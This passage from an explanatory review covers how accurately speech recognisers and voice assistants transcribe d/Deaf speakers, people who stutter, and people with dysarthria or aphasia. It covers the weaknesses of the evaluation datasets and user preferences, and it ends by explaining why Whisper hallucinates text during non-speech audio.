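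The team used 45 of these recordings. A listener with no experience of deaf speech helped to sort them into 15 good ones (scores of 40 and above), 16 mediocre ones and 14 poor ones. Microsoft's system had an error rate of 77% overall and 53% on the good recordings. Its error rate was 18% for five hearing people who read sentences from the same test, even though they recorded on a phone in a noisy laboratory. The gap would probably have been wider in matching conditions.

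The 53% figure means the recogniser got about half of the highest-rated speakers' words wrong. This is striking because, according to *Deaf, Hard of Hearing, and Hearing Perspectives on using Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), which drew on the same institute's ratings, most hearing people should be able to understand these speakers with some effort.

Zhao and colleagues' 9.5% for highly intelligible speakers suggests that this failure has become much less common. The two tests used different recordings, and their categories don't match exactly, but the drop from 53% to 9.5% is probably too large for those differences to explain. There is no comparable sign of progress for people with low intelligibility. Newer systems may do better with them, but the public rankings leave out deaf speech, so they don't measure this.

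### Voice commands are easier than conversation

A more encouraging result comes from Gallaudet University, a university for deaf and hard-of-hearing students in Washington, DC. In *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants*, DeVries, Okosi and colleagues (2026) asked 20 d/Deaf and hard-of-hearing adults to give Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, spoken commands for tasks such as changing the colour of a lamp. They then transcribed each person's speech from video and compared it with Alexa's own record.

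Alexa made no errors with ten of the 20 participants. Error rates were below 10% for another five and between 10% and 31% for three. Alexa understood nothing that the last two said, and it often failed to respond even to the wake word, the name that makes the device start listening. The team had arranged for a trained researcher in another room to repeat the participants' commands to the device, because it wasn't sure Alexa would understand any of them.

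DeVries and colleagues warn against reading too much into these results. Only a limited number of word sequences make sense as Alexa commands, so Alexa can often identify the right one even if several sounds are unclear. The team also left filler words and false starts out of its transcripts because Alexa tends to ignore them. Participants had to use spoken English every day or be interested in speaking to a voice assistant, which probably excluded many people whose speech is hardest for recognisers to transcribe. Newer assistants that hold open-ended conversations may lose some of the advantage of a limited set of commands.

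Live captioning of longer speech is harder. In *EvolveCaptions*, Wu and Jain (2025) had 12 d/Deaf and hard-of-hearing people each read five scripts of about 600 words aloud in online sessions, while Whisper's small "base" model captioned them as they spoke. The median error rate fell from 49.5% on the first script to 34.5% by the fifth, after the team had fine-tuned a copy of the model on a few minutes of each person's speech.

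Deafness can't account for all of the 49.5%. Two of the 12 speakers lost their hearing in their twenties, one of them only mildly, so their speech was probably close to that of hearing people. The base model has 74 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as Whisper's large models, and the software transcribed short pieces of audio as they arrived, with little context. No hearing people read the scripts, so the study can't separate the effect of the speakers' speech from that of the software. It does show how well a free model small enough to run on an ordinary laptop might transcribe a d/Deaf person's speech.

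### Would a person have understood?

Comparisons with human listeners help to show how much of the gap better software could close. A recogniser's error is avoidable in principle if a stranger can understand the sentence, but may not be if no listener can make it out.

Early comparisons of human and machine recognition of deaf speech had conflicting results. In 2017, Bigham and colleagues recorded five deaf people who each spoke ten common commands for Amazon's Echo speaker. Google's recogniser had an average error rate of just over 40%. Workers hired through Mechanical Turk had an error rate of over 90% and understood only one speaker well, a person who had become deaf later in life. When the workers could choose from a list of the ten commands, they picked the right one 67% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

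Fok and colleagues found the reverse a year later. They used 150 sentences from the Rochester recordings, spoken by people with intelligibility scores of 30, 40 or 50. Google's recogniser had an average error rate of 70%, compared with 54% for individual Mechanical Turk workers. The workers' error rate was 11% lower than Google's for speakers who scored 30, and the gap grew to 43% for those who scored 50. For speakers who scored 10 or 20, both people and software got at least 97% of the words wrong.

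Fok and colleagues also used command recordings that Bigham's team had collected, and the order was again reversed, with an error rate of 84% for Google and 54% for the workers. Scoring may explain part of this, because Fok and colleagues capped the error rate at 100%, so a worker who typed a long wrong guess was penalized less than under the usual formula. But the cap can't explain why Google's error rate was about twice as high in the later test. The choice of clips could make that much difference with five speakers or fewer, and so could changes to Google's software.

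#### How listeners use context

Fok and colleagues found that changing the playback speed of deaf speech made no significant difference to how well people understood it, probably because deaf speakers don't slow down evenly. Context mattered much more. When the team cut sentences into single words, workers recovered only 32% of the words even for speakers with the top score, and 3% for speakers who scored 30. Telling workers they were about to hear Alexa commands lowered their error rate from 54% to 40%.

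Groups did better still. When the team passed each command through ten rounds of workers, with each round able to see five guesses from the one before, the error rate fell to 17%. But wrong guesses could also spread. Early workers heard "Alexa, play music by Pearl Jam" as a request for a band called "Burn Them", and later workers tended to repeat the mistake. For Clarke sentences from speakers who scored 30, groups came to agree on transcripts no more accurate than one person's.

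A recogniser's decoder relies on context in a similar way, and some d/Deaf users have noticed the errors this can cause. One of Wu and Jain's participants, an 85-year-old man with profound hearing loss, said captions sometimes replaced a word he had used because it didn't fit the context.

#### Whisper and strangers listening to children

Zhang and colleagues, mainly at Australia's National Acoustic Laboratories, report the closest match between a modern recogniser and human listeners. They used recordings of 58 five-year-olds, each repeating ten short sentences such as "That is a big bed". Adults with no experience of deaf children's speech wrote down what they heard, and Whisper large-v2 transcribed the same recordings.

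| Children | Whisper large-v2 | Three sets of human transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Normal hearing (24) | 20.5% | 15.2–19.2% |
| Cochlear implants (10) | 22.8% | 18.7–21.2% |
| Hearing aids (24) | 40.7% | 30.8–32.8% |

Whisper's error rate was slightly higher than that of listeners who didn't know the children, both for hearing children and for children with implants. For children with hearing aids, it was 8 to 10 percentage points higher. The children with implants had more severe hearing loss but clearer speech than those with hearing aids, so the degree of hearing loss alone is a poor predictor of how well a recogniser will do.

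The test conditions favoured the software. The team chose Whisper, the most accurate of the models it had tried on these children's recordings, which gave Whisper a slight advantage. The children had no other speech difficulties, according to their parents, and wore headset microphones in a quiet room. *Evaluating Speech to Text for Children with Speech Impairment* included children whose hearing loss had caused an articulation disorder, as well as children with other conditions, and found substantial errors in all the models it tested, including Whisper.

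Zhang and colleagues conclude that Whisper could help clinics measure how intelligible a child's speech is, which normally takes a panel of listeners. The idea is reasonable for children with implants. For children with hearing aids, however, the scores would make their speech seem harder to understand than strangers find it, and these children most need an accurate measurement.

#### People who know the speaker

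Family and colleagues are a harder standard for software to meet than strangers, but there is less evidence on how well they understand deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. Fok and colleagues cite research from the 1980s in which experience helped listeners somewhat, but experienced listeners still found deaf speech difficult. In DeVries and colleagues' study, the trained researcher who repeated the commands didn't understand everyone, even though she or he could see the speakers on video.

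Some deaf and hard-of-hearing people can talk with colleagues much more easily than they can use speech recognition. One participant who struggled with Alexa had grown up speaking and had worked in government, where hearing people understood them. The comparisons above did not include transcripts of the same recordings by relatives or colleagues. Systems got 86% of words wrong for Zhao and colleagues' least intelligible speakers, and it is unclear how many of those words a familiar listener would have caught.

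### What small, old, read-aloud collections can support

Nearly all these results come from people reading or repeating set sentences. A script is especially useful when a speaker is hard to understand, because a transcriber may not be able to write a reliable reference for their conversation. As with accents, error rates are probably higher in real conversations.

Reading aloud can also make recognition less accurate for some speakers. English is a second language for many people who grew up signing, and they may stumble over a script as other learners do. The size of this effect is unknown because the studies don't compare the same people reading and talking freely.

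The age of the recordings matters because hearing care has changed. Clinics now fit many children with implants in their first years, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this can bring a child's speech close to that of hearing children. A recogniser's error rate on adults who grew up without implants may therefore be higher than its error rate on today's deaf teenagers. It would still be relevant to older people and to those who can't get or don't want an implant.

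The choice of speakers matters more. The Rochester collection comes from an institute that teaches deaf and hard-of-hearing students, most of whom have probably lived with hearing loss since childhood. Most people with hearing loss develop it gradually in later life and go on speaking much as before. An average of 52.6% or 77% is therefore a poor guide to how well speech recognition works for them, and a developer can't conclude from their results that its product works for deaf people.

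Larger collections of atypical speech exist, but they contain few deaf speakers. The Speech Accessibility Project is a major American effort to record such speech. *Personalized Fine-Tuning with Controllable Synthetic Speech from LLM-Generated Transcripts* (2025) used a version with roughly 333 hours of audio from 430 participants, who had Parkinson's disease, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or the effects of a stroke. That version included no group with hearing loss. *Automatic Speech Recognition of Conversational Speech in Individuals With Disordered Speech* tested recognisers on conversations from Google's Project Euphonia, which also collects impaired speech. One of the study's 27 participants had a hearing impairment.

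#### Languages other than English

All the error rates above are for English. Most work in other languages does not set out to compare deaf with hearing speakers. *Improving Speech Recognition for Japanese Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing People*, by Takahashi, Wakabayashi and colleagues, adapts a Japanese recogniser by replacing layers of its encoder. In Shanghai, *Comparison of the Automatic Speech Recognition System and the Traditional Method* compares software with the usual ways of rating intelligibility for 94 children with hearing loss, aged two and a half to 15.

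*Automating Speech Audiometry in Quiet and in Noise* describes a French project's speech recogniser for hearing tests, which scores patients as they repeat the words they hear. Its scores did not differ significantly from those of human experts. But the evaluation included few people with severe hearing loss and nobody with a cochlear implant, and severe loss can alter speech enough to hurt recognition, according to the paper. If the software misrecognised a patient's pronunciation, it would mark a correctly heard word as wrong and make the patient's hearing look worse than it was.

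Published studies show that recognisers make many more errors with d/Deaf speakers as a group, and that how well strangers understand a d/Deaf speaker is a good guide to whether recognisers will. There is too little evidence to rank current products or to estimate what share of d/Deaf people could rely on one. Doing either would require recordings of ordinary conversation from hundreds of speakers of different ages and hearing histories.

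### Speaking, typing or signing to machines

d/Deaf people disagree about whether they want to talk to machines at all, and many want more than one option. Several of DeVries and colleagues' participants had assumed that voice assistants were useless to them and changed their minds during the session. One said, "When I saw that it understood every command I gave it, I was shocked". Another planned to go home and try out a device they already owned. Others found the experience discouraging, especially those whom Alexa couldn't understand.

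Deaf and hard-of-hearing people who use speech often do extra work to make speech recognition succeed. Wu and Jain's participants described slowing down, over-articulating, rehearsing what they would say, moving to quieter places, and giving up and typing. One woman said that caption failures in work meetings made her anxious about whether she was speaking clearly enough. This extra work hides part of the burden of poor recognition, as it does for African Americans who change how they speak to be recognised. Participants most liked that Wu and Jain's system adapted to them, whereas they usually had to adapt to the software.

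Some deaf and hard-of-hearing people don't want to use their voice as input, even when speech recognition works for them. One of the Gallaudet participants didn't want other people to come to depend on their voice, because speaking brings social expectations they would rather avoid. Participants also valued typing, particularly when speaking was tiring or their speech was less clear than usual.

Typing does not fully replace speech. DeVries and colleagues cite an estimate that typing is three to four times slower than speaking. Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology argue in *Accessibility for Deaf and Hard of Hearing Users* that typing also prevents hands-free use and requires fluent written English, which not everyone who grew up with American Sign Language has. They argue for assistants that people can sign to. They add that a d/Deaf person may have little choice about living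 with a smart speaker, because hearing members of the household bring it home.

The Gallaudet study compared three ways of giving commands. Participants used their own voices, spoke to the hidden researcher who repeated their words to Alexa, or tapped a language model's suggestions on a tablet. They rated each method on a standard usability scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Usability score | Share who found it easiest | Typical time for a command and Alexa's response |
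|---|---|---|---|
| Own voice | 59.6 | 35% | 2 seconds |
| Researcher repeating the words | 62.5 | 20% | 5 seconds |
| Tapping suggestions | 63.5 | 45% | 8–10 seconds |

The differences in usability were not statistically significant. More people found tapping easiest than any other method, yet more than half rated touch poorly as an alternative to speech. This is probably because tapping worked at a table but not for someone who was cooking or had fallen and needed help. People whose speech Alexa recognized less accurately gave the voice method lower ratings, but error rates accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in ratings (r = −0.51).

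Even when a voice assistant recognizes a deaf or hard-of-hearing person's speech perfectly, its spoken replies can be hard for that person to hear. The title of Blair and Abdullah's *It Didn't Sound Good with My Cochlear Implants* (2020) refers to this problem.

Signing scored higher than any of the three methods. In an earlier study that DeVries and colleagues cite, 23 deaf participants used American Sign Language with Alexa and gave it an average usability score of 71.6, against 61.4 for Alexa's own touch controls. The studies involved different people and tasks, so the comparison is rough. Most of the Gallaudet participants, all of whom used both English and some sign, were also very interested in an assistant that recognises signing. So people who want speech recognition to work often want sign language to have equal status too.

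In both that study and a later one by DeVries's group, however, a hidden person interpreted the signs. DeVries and colleagues report that sign input for assistants hasn't moved beyond such experiments. If recognisers can't transcribe someone's speech, that person has to type, tap or have a phone speak for them. In 2017, Bigham and colleagues had a phone speak ten commands to an Echo, which answered them all correctly. The phone had to be loud and fairly close to the Echo, which is hard to judge for someone who can't hear the phone.

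## Stuttering, dysarthria and aphasia

Stuttering, dysarthria and aphasia affect speaking itself, unlike hearing loss, and each breaks a different assumption built into speech recognisers. Stuttering interrupts the flow of speech, dysarthria distorts its sounds, and aphasia affects the choice and order of words.

About 1% of people stutter, which means they know what they want to say but can't always say it smoothly. They may repeat a sound or word ("t-t-two tablets"), stretch a sound ("nnnoon") or block, when the voice stops before or inside a word. Recognisers learn mostly from fluent speech, in which a long silence means that the speaker has finished. Repetitions add extra sounds, and blocks put silence in the middle of a sentence.

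Dysarthria is weakness, stiffness or poor coordination of the muscles used for speech. Its causes include stroke, cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease and ALS, which destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. People with dysarthria choose the right words in the right order, but their consonants blur, their voice may be weak or nasal, and their pace may be uneven. *EasyCall corpus* (2021), which describes a collection of Italian recordings, gives the example of a speaker who can't pronounce "st", so that "stop" sounds like "top". A recogniser that transcribes this as "top" matches the sound but gets the word wrong.

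Aphasia is a language impairment, most often after a stroke, that can make it hard to find words, build sentences or understand speech. A nurse with aphasia might say "please take two tables at noon" with every sound clear. Whisper's decoder favours words that fluent writers would probably use next, so it may change "tables" to "tablets". This would help a patient reading captions but mislead a therapist counting word-finding errors. The decoder could also choose a wrong word, and then the reader would lose the clue that "tables" provides.

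One person can have more than one of these conditions. A stroke, for instance, can cause both dysarthria and aphasia.

### Voice commands from people who stutter

In *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, Lea, Huang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 61 people who stutter and tested Apple's recogniser on recordings of 91, most of whom had also taken the survey. Each person recorded 121 commands for a voice assistant, and most added ten short dictated messages. They made up their own wording from prompts such as "Find the lyrics to a song that you like". A speech-language pathologist graded each person's stutter by the share of words it affected.

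| Stutter (share of words affected) | People | Average word error rate | People with an error rate under 10% | Commands misinterpreted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (up to 5%) | 25 | 4.8% | 84% | 4.9% |
| Moderate (6–20%) | 44 | 13.6% | 64% | 7.3% |
| Severe (over 20%) | 22 | 49.2% | 27% | 18.4% |

For people with severe stutters, the values in the last column are much lower than the word error rate. This is because an assistant only has to choose the right action, whereas dictation has to get every word right.

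Among the 41 people recorded in the second phase, all with moderate or severe stutters, 81% of the recogniser's errors were inserted words. People who often repeated parts of words had far higher error rates (a correlation of 0.85), because the recogniser turned the repeated syllables into words. One person's attempt at "vocabulary" could come out as "vocab cab Cavaleri". Blocks had no significant effect on the error rate.

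Blocks did cause a different failure, in the endpointer, the program a voice assistant uses to judge when the user has finished speaking. Apple had set its endpointer to cut off about 3% of commands from the general public, but it cut off 23.8% of the commands from these 41 people, and more than half of the commands from seven of them. The more often people blocked, the more often it cut them off. A survey participant said of their smart speaker, "It creates a sense of having to rush which makes my speech worse."

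Making the endpointer wait longer reduced the share of truncated commands to 2.5%, but raised the typical delay before the assistant responded from about half a second to over two seconds. A button that the user holds down while speaking avoids this trade-off. All 27 survey participants whose devices had such a button found it useful.

Lea and colleagues also adjusted the recogniser without retraining its neural network. They gave more weight to likely sequences of words, penalised extra words and deleted improbable repetitions from the transcript. Together, these changes cut the average error rate for the 41 speakers from 25.4% to 9.9%. General progress had also lowered the error rate on recordings from all 91 people, from 29.5% with Apple's autumn 2017 system to 19.9% with its spring 2022 system.

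These figures probably understate the problem in public settings. Participants recorded themselves in quiet places, and some said they hardly stutter when alone. Job interviews and conversations with supervisors are harder. In a later survey of 40 people who stutter, most said they stutter much more in formal situations or with certain people.

### Whisper and other recognisers on stuttered speech

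Other recognisers also struggle with stuttered speech. Mujtaba, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Transcription*, tested six systems in March 2024 on 2.2 hours of reading and interviews from FluencyBank, a collection of recordings of people who stutter. Whisper had the lowest error rate (12.1%), followed by Microsoft's system (16.8%), RevAI's (26.3%), Google's (27.5%), the wav2vec 2.0 model (38.0%) and IBM's system (47.6%).

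To find out how much of this was due to stuttering, the team removed the disfluencies from the transcripts and had a synthetic voice read them. Whisper's error rate on the synthetic version was 6.3%. But the synthetic voice also lacked the background noise, accents and mumbling of a real interview, so stuttering accounts for only part of the difference.

Conversely, the team added artificial stutters to audiobook recordings, and Whisper's error rate rose from 3.1% to 19.8%. Silent blocks inside words had little effect (4%), but stretched sounds raised the error rate to 32%, and inserted "um"s and "uh"s raised it to 41%. The artificial stutters may exaggerate the effect of stretching, because the software made some sounds up to 25 times their natural length. In Lea and colleagues' recordings of real stuttering, stretched sounds had no statistically significant effect on errors. Scoring probably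 explains part of the 41%, because the reference transcripts left out the added "um"s, so a recogniser that transcribed them correctly would be marked wrong.

A fairer comparison uses fluent and stuttered speech from the same kind of recording. In *J-j-j-just Stutter*, Sridhar and Wu (2025) tested Whisper on 2,621 three-second clips from podcasts featuring people who stutter, 542 of them fluent. Large-v3 had an error rate of 23.0% on the fluent clips and 42.0% on the stuttered ones, compared with 23.4% and 48.9% for large-v2. Clips this short give Whisper little context, which raises both rates, but the gap between fluent and stuttered speech was smaller for the newer version. Repeated sounds were the hardest kind of stutter for both versions, with more than twice the error rate of fluent speech.

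### Should a transcript keep the repetitions?

All these error rates depend on what the reference transcript contains. Suppose the nurse says "please please take two tablets at noon". A verbatim transcript keeps both copies of "please", and an intended-speech transcript keeps one. The choice of reference decides which recogniser looks better:

| Recogniser's output | Scored against verbatim reference | Scored against intended reference |
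|---|---|---|
| "please please take two tablets at noon" | 0% | 17% |
| "please take two tablets at noon" | 14% | 0% |

Researchers often don't state whether they want a system to transcribe stuttered speech verbatim or as the speaker intended it. *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (Toyin, Apampa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 papers on technology for stuttered speech. About 59% of those on recognition aimed for intended speech, usually without saying so. In about 7% of the papers mainly about recognition, the reviewers couldn't tell which was the goal.

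In a survey of 40 people who stutter and 30 speech-language pathologists, the people who stutter generally found intended-speech transcripts more useful, since they want to send a message without every repetition. The pathologists preferred verbatim transcripts for assessment and planning therapy.

Preferences also vary with the situation. Tang, Li and Wu (2026), in *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation*, interviewed four people who stutter about transcripts of their own speech. They wanted the stutter left out of voice commands and text messages, but saw value in keeping it in transcripts of conversations with strangers. One woman recalled a job interview in which her stuttering was mistaken for incompetence, and wished she had an accurate record to argue her case.

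A recogniser should therefore be able to produce both versions, and the speaker should normally choose between them. Newer models may make this harder. When a speaker in one clip repeated the first sound of "just", Whisper large-v2 wrote "So, j-j-j-j-j-just" and large-v3 wrote "so just". Large-v3 was also worse than large-v2 at keeping repeated words, though it was better on every other kind of stutter under both ways of scoring.

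Verbatim references are uncertain because listeners disagree about what counts as a stutter. In the podcast collection that Sridhar and Wu used, the original annotators' agreement scores (where 1 is perfect) were 0.62 for repeated words, 0.25 for blocks and 0.11 for stretched sounds. Sridhar, who stutters, changed the labels on over a quarter of the sampled clips, often because annotators had mistaken a thinking pause for a stutter. Tang and colleagues found that even people who stutter sometimes disagree with each other, and that a speaker may experience a block where a listener hears a repetition.

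### A Mandarin dataset built by people who stutter

Companies and universities usually decide what speech to collect and who may use it, but StammerTalk, an online community of Chinese-speaking people who stutter, organised its own collection. *I Want to Publicize My Stutter* (Li and Wu, 2024) follows the project from December 2022, when the community's leaders first discussed the idea with a researcher at AImpower, a Californian organisation that works on speech technology with people who stutter. StammerTalk had no budget, staff or legal status. Volunteers spent more than a year designing and running the recording sessions and checking the results.

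AS-70 was the first collection of stuttered speech in Mandarin. It has 50 hours of conversation and recited voice commands from 72 people, according to *Our Collective Voices*, a later analysis of the data. Its transcripts are verbatim, and its labels mark stutters word by word. Professional annotators who don't stutter labelled the speech, and their supervisors and one researcher who stutters reviewed the labels.

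Li and Wu report that participants joined to help the community and meet other people who stutter, not for money, and that many enjoyed the sessions and felt less need to hide their stutter afterwards. The researchers worked closely with the community, so their account is likely to be sympathetic. The project also had practical problems, notably with data laws that differ between the countries where members live. In a later study of people who stutter in the United States and China, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that both groups wanted strong privacy protection and continuing information about how developers use their recordings.

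Many participants recited the same phrases in the command recordings. The organisers of a 2024 competition divided the data again so that no command appeared in both the training and test sets. *Findings of the 2024 Mandarin Stuttering Event Detection and Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) explains that the overlap would have inflated the results.

### TORGO, UASpeech and shared prompts

The same weakness affects the two English collections used in most dysarthria research. TORGO has 13.5 hours of words and sentences from eight people with dysarthria, caused by cerebral palsy or ALS, and seven people without it. UASpeech is larger, with 103 hours from 16 people with dysarthria and 13 without, but it contains only single words. Its intelligibility bands run from "very low" (up to 25%) to "high" (over 75%), based on the share of each speaker's words that five strangers transcribed correctly.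 *Cross-lingual Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Improved Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2022) reports that the UASpeech speakers with dysarthria have cerebral palsy and are aged 19 to 58.

Every UASpeech speaker read three blocks of 255 words. Each block contains the same 155 words and 100 that appear in no other block. According to *Use of Speech Impairment Severity for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2023), researchers usually train on the first and third blocks and test on the second. The system has therefore trained on 61% of the test words in the test speaker's own voice. Many teams also train on the second block from the speakers without dysarthria, so every test word appears in the training data in somebody's voice. *Differentiable and Severity-invariant Discrete Tokens for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) still uses this split for UASpeech and a similar one for TORGO,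 with two-thirds of the dysarthric speech for training and the rest for testing.

Recognition is easier when the same prompts appear in the training and test data, because the system can choose from words it was trained on. Whole sentences can help even more. If a recogniser has trained on ten people reading "please take two tablets at noon", it may need to recognise only the first two words for the decoder to fill in the rest. Sharing speakers between training and test data also helps, since the system has adapted to their voices. A low error rate under these conditions is a fair guide for someone who will train a system on a fixed list of commands, but a poor one for a new user who wants to dictate a letter.

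### Error rates by severity

Unadapted recognisers avoid most of this problem because nobody has deliberately trained them on the prompts. Alsayegh and Masood (2025), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, ran eight commercial systems on TORGO in September 2025, using 732 recordings of at least three words each. Five of the eight had these word error rates:

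| System | Mild dysarthria | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 1.6% | 17.7% | 52.9% |
| AssemblyAI | 1.7% | 18.2% | 51.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 17.9% | 60.1% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 2.8% | 21.8% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.3% | 22.5% | 65.7% |

Speech recognition systems transcribed people with mild dysarthria about as accurately as anyone else, but every system got more than half the words wrong for people with severe dysarthria. Intelligibility made a similar difference among d/Deaf speakers, whose transcripts ranged from nearly perfect to useless.

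The exact figures are less certain. Only two speakers had mild dysarthria, two had moderate and four had severe, and the severity labels compare speakers within TORGO instead of following a clinical scale. Averaged over the eight systems, error rates for the severe speakers ranged from 49.3% for one man to 77.5% for another. Alsayegh and Masood also capped the error rate of each recording at 100%, which understates the worst failures. TORGO has been public for years, so some of the companies may have trained on it. The Whisper version is also uncertain. Alsayegh and Masood call it large-v3, but they used an OpenAI service that Sridhar and Wu describe as large-v2.

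General-purpose language models did no better than conventional recognisers on severe dysarthria, even though they can use context to guess unclear words. GPT-4o sometimes wrote its transcript in a different language. Instructing it to transcribe the English speech verbatim lowered its error rate on severe dysarthria to 52.9%, mainly by preventing these language switches, but similar instructions did not consistently help Google's Gemini models.

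Describing the speaker's symptoms doesn't seem to help much either. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) gave models clinicians' descriptions such as "breathy voice" or "imprecise consonants". Even after fine-tuning to use these descriptions, Mistral's Voxtral Small did equally well with correct and incorrect ones. Google's Gemma-4-E2B gained slightly from correct descriptions in two of the conditions.

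Whisper performed similarly on a larger set of speakers. *Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) tested it on 23 hours of recordings from the Speech Accessibility Project, and the model got about a fifth of the words wrong for speakers with low-severity impairments and more than half for those with high-severity impairments. A wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned on the project's recordings had an error rate about 17 percentage points lower than Whisper's for the high-severity group but slightly higher for people with milder impairments.

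Isolated words are especially difficult to recognize, as they are with deaf speech. In *Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech* (2025), Whisper's turbo version got far more characters wrong on UASpeech's isolated words than on TORGO, although UASpeech's poorer audio explains part of the difference. Removing background noise with software reduced errors on isolated dysarthric words but not on sentences.

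Outside English, tests have been small and error rates high. In 2021, two recognisers had error rates of 61.9% and 135.3% on dysarthric commands in the Italian EasyCall recordings, compared with 6.6% and 27.4% on the same commands from healthy speakers. *Improved Dysarthric Speech to Text Conversion via TTS Personalization* (2025) tested four unadapted systems on one Hungarian speaker. Their error rates on the final test set ranged from 65% for a model trained specially for Hungarian to 76% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, with Whisper's turbo version at 68%.

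### The Speech Accessibility Project

The University of Illinois runs the Speech Accessibility Project with support from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The project records people with any of five conditions, including Parkinson's disease, Down syndrome and stroke. Its collection has grown quickly, from 253 speakers and 175 hours in an early release to more than 500 speakers and 400 hours in the version for its 2025 recognition challenge. By May 2026, researchers were working with recordings of 959 people, more than a hundred times the number of speakers with dysarthria in TORGO.

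Most of the material is scripted. *Robust Cross-Etiology and Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2025) reports that in the early release 67% of the sentences were commands for digital assistants, 22% were other sentences to read aloud, and 11% were spontaneous answers to prompts. Results on the whole collection therefore measure how well systems recognize commands more than how well they recognize conversation.

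The project's test sets correct the main fault of the older collections. The early release had 190 people in the training set, 21 in the development set (for adjusting a system) and 42 in the test set, with nobody in more than one. The organisers also split both the development and test sets into a part that reuses some sentences from the training set, read by different people, and a part with only new sentences. Researchers can compare a system's error rates on the two parts to see how much it benefits from familiar text.

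Outside researchers may use the recordings, but the organisers kept the test set back for the challenge. This prevents teams from tuning their systems to it, but makes some later results hard to compare. *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* (2026), for example, used the development set for testing because the test labels weren't available.

The speakers' intelligibility ratings cluster heavily at the mildest level, so an average error rate over the collection mostly describes people whom strangers can understand. Reporting results by severity avoids this if the most severe group has enough speakers.

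### Who is missing from the tests

The Speech Accessibility Project's five groups leave out several common causes of dysarthria, such as multiple sclerosis and traumatic brain injury. The project doesn't cover stuttering either, so most evidence on stuttering still comes from datasets with a few dozen speakers each.

Few datasets of atypical speech include children. Stuttering usually begins in early childhood, but only two of the eight major stuttering datasets listed by Tang and colleagues are described as including children, 47 in all. The UASpeech speakers with dysarthria were all adults under 60, whereas strokes and Parkinson's disease mostly affect older people. Recognisers make many errors even with children who have no impairment, so error rates measured on adults are probably too low for a child who stutters or has cerebral palsy.

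English dominates this research, as it does the rest of the field. Of the 228 stuttering papers that Toyin and colleagues reviewed, 152 covered English, 22 German, 17 Mandarin, and five each Hindi and Marathi. No other language had more than three. More than 90% of the people who stutter in their survey spoke at least two languages, and a person's stuttering can differ between languages. A voice assistant that works well for someone in English may therefore fail in their other language.

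Aphasia has the most limited evidence of the three conditions. TORGO and UASpeech contain only speakers with dysarthria and comparison speakers, and the Speech Accessibility Project groups its stroke survivors by cause, without separating those who have trouble finding words from those who have trouble pronouncing them. The best-known test of Whisper on people with aphasia, which used recordings from AphasiaBank, looked for invented text. Scoring is also harder than for stuttering, where a transcriber can usually tell which word the speaker meant. When a person with aphasia says "tables", only that person may know whether they meant "tablets", and they may be unable to say so.

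## Text the speaker never said

Speech recognition systems can hallucinate whole sentences that nobody spoke. On clear recordings, this happens much less often than an ordinary wrong word. But the invented text is usually fluent and grammatical, so a reader without the recording may not suspect an error.

### Four kinds of wrong words

Hallucination is easy to confuse with mishearing, repetition loops and tidied-up grammar. Each could affect the nurse's words:

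| Error | What the nurse said | Transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Mishearing | please take two tablets at noon | please take two tablets at moon |
| Repetition loop | please take two tablets at noon | please take two tablets at noon at noon at noon at noon |
| Tidied-up grammar | he taking two tablets at noon | he is taking two tablets at noon |
| Hallucination | please take two tablets at noon | please take two tablets at noon. Call the ward if the rash spreads. |

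A mishearing starts from real sounds, so a reader can often work out the original. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of invented text, gives the example of "orchestra violence" for "orchestra violins". Tidied-up grammar changes how a person spoke but usually keeps the meaning, and loops, where the system repeats the same words, are easy to see. But if the system invents a nurse's remark about a rash, nothing in the transcript shows that the nurse never made it.

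For the hallucination dataset *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) told human annotators to mark text with "no phonetic correspondence with the content of the audio signal". The annotators counted a loop as a hallucination only if the speaker had never said the repeated phrase. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by much the same team, counted every loop. Hallucination rates from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

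### Why a recogniser invents text

Whisper's decoder gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the audio and on the text so far:

P(next token | audio, text so far)

When speech is clear, the audio makes one token far more likely than the rest. When a window contains only a humming fridge, the audio favours no word in particular, and the expression is close to

P(next token | text so far)

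which is what a text-only language model computes. The right output would be the token that ends the transcript. But OpenAI trained Whisper mostly on windows that contained speech, so the decoder rarely had to stop before writing anything, and a common opening phrase can be more probable than an immediate stop.

The invented phrases probably come from captions in the training data, which often show text while nobody is speaking, such as a subtitler's credit over closing music. When Barański and colleagues ran Whisper large-v3 on recordings without speech, 25% of the invented transcripts were "thank you" and 10% were "thanks for watching". Others credited the Amara subtitling community. The phrases vary by language. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) merges four public lists into 40,891 phrases in 100 languages, including the Russian for "to be continued".

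A comparison with a different kind of recogniser supports this explanation. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 and a Conformer-CTC model on 8,732 short clips of city sounds. The CTC model labels each moment of audio with a piece of a word or a blank, and has no decoder that writes text. Whisper produced text for 99.97% of the clips and the CTC model for 13.5%. The two models also had different training data, so the decoder may not account for the whole difference.

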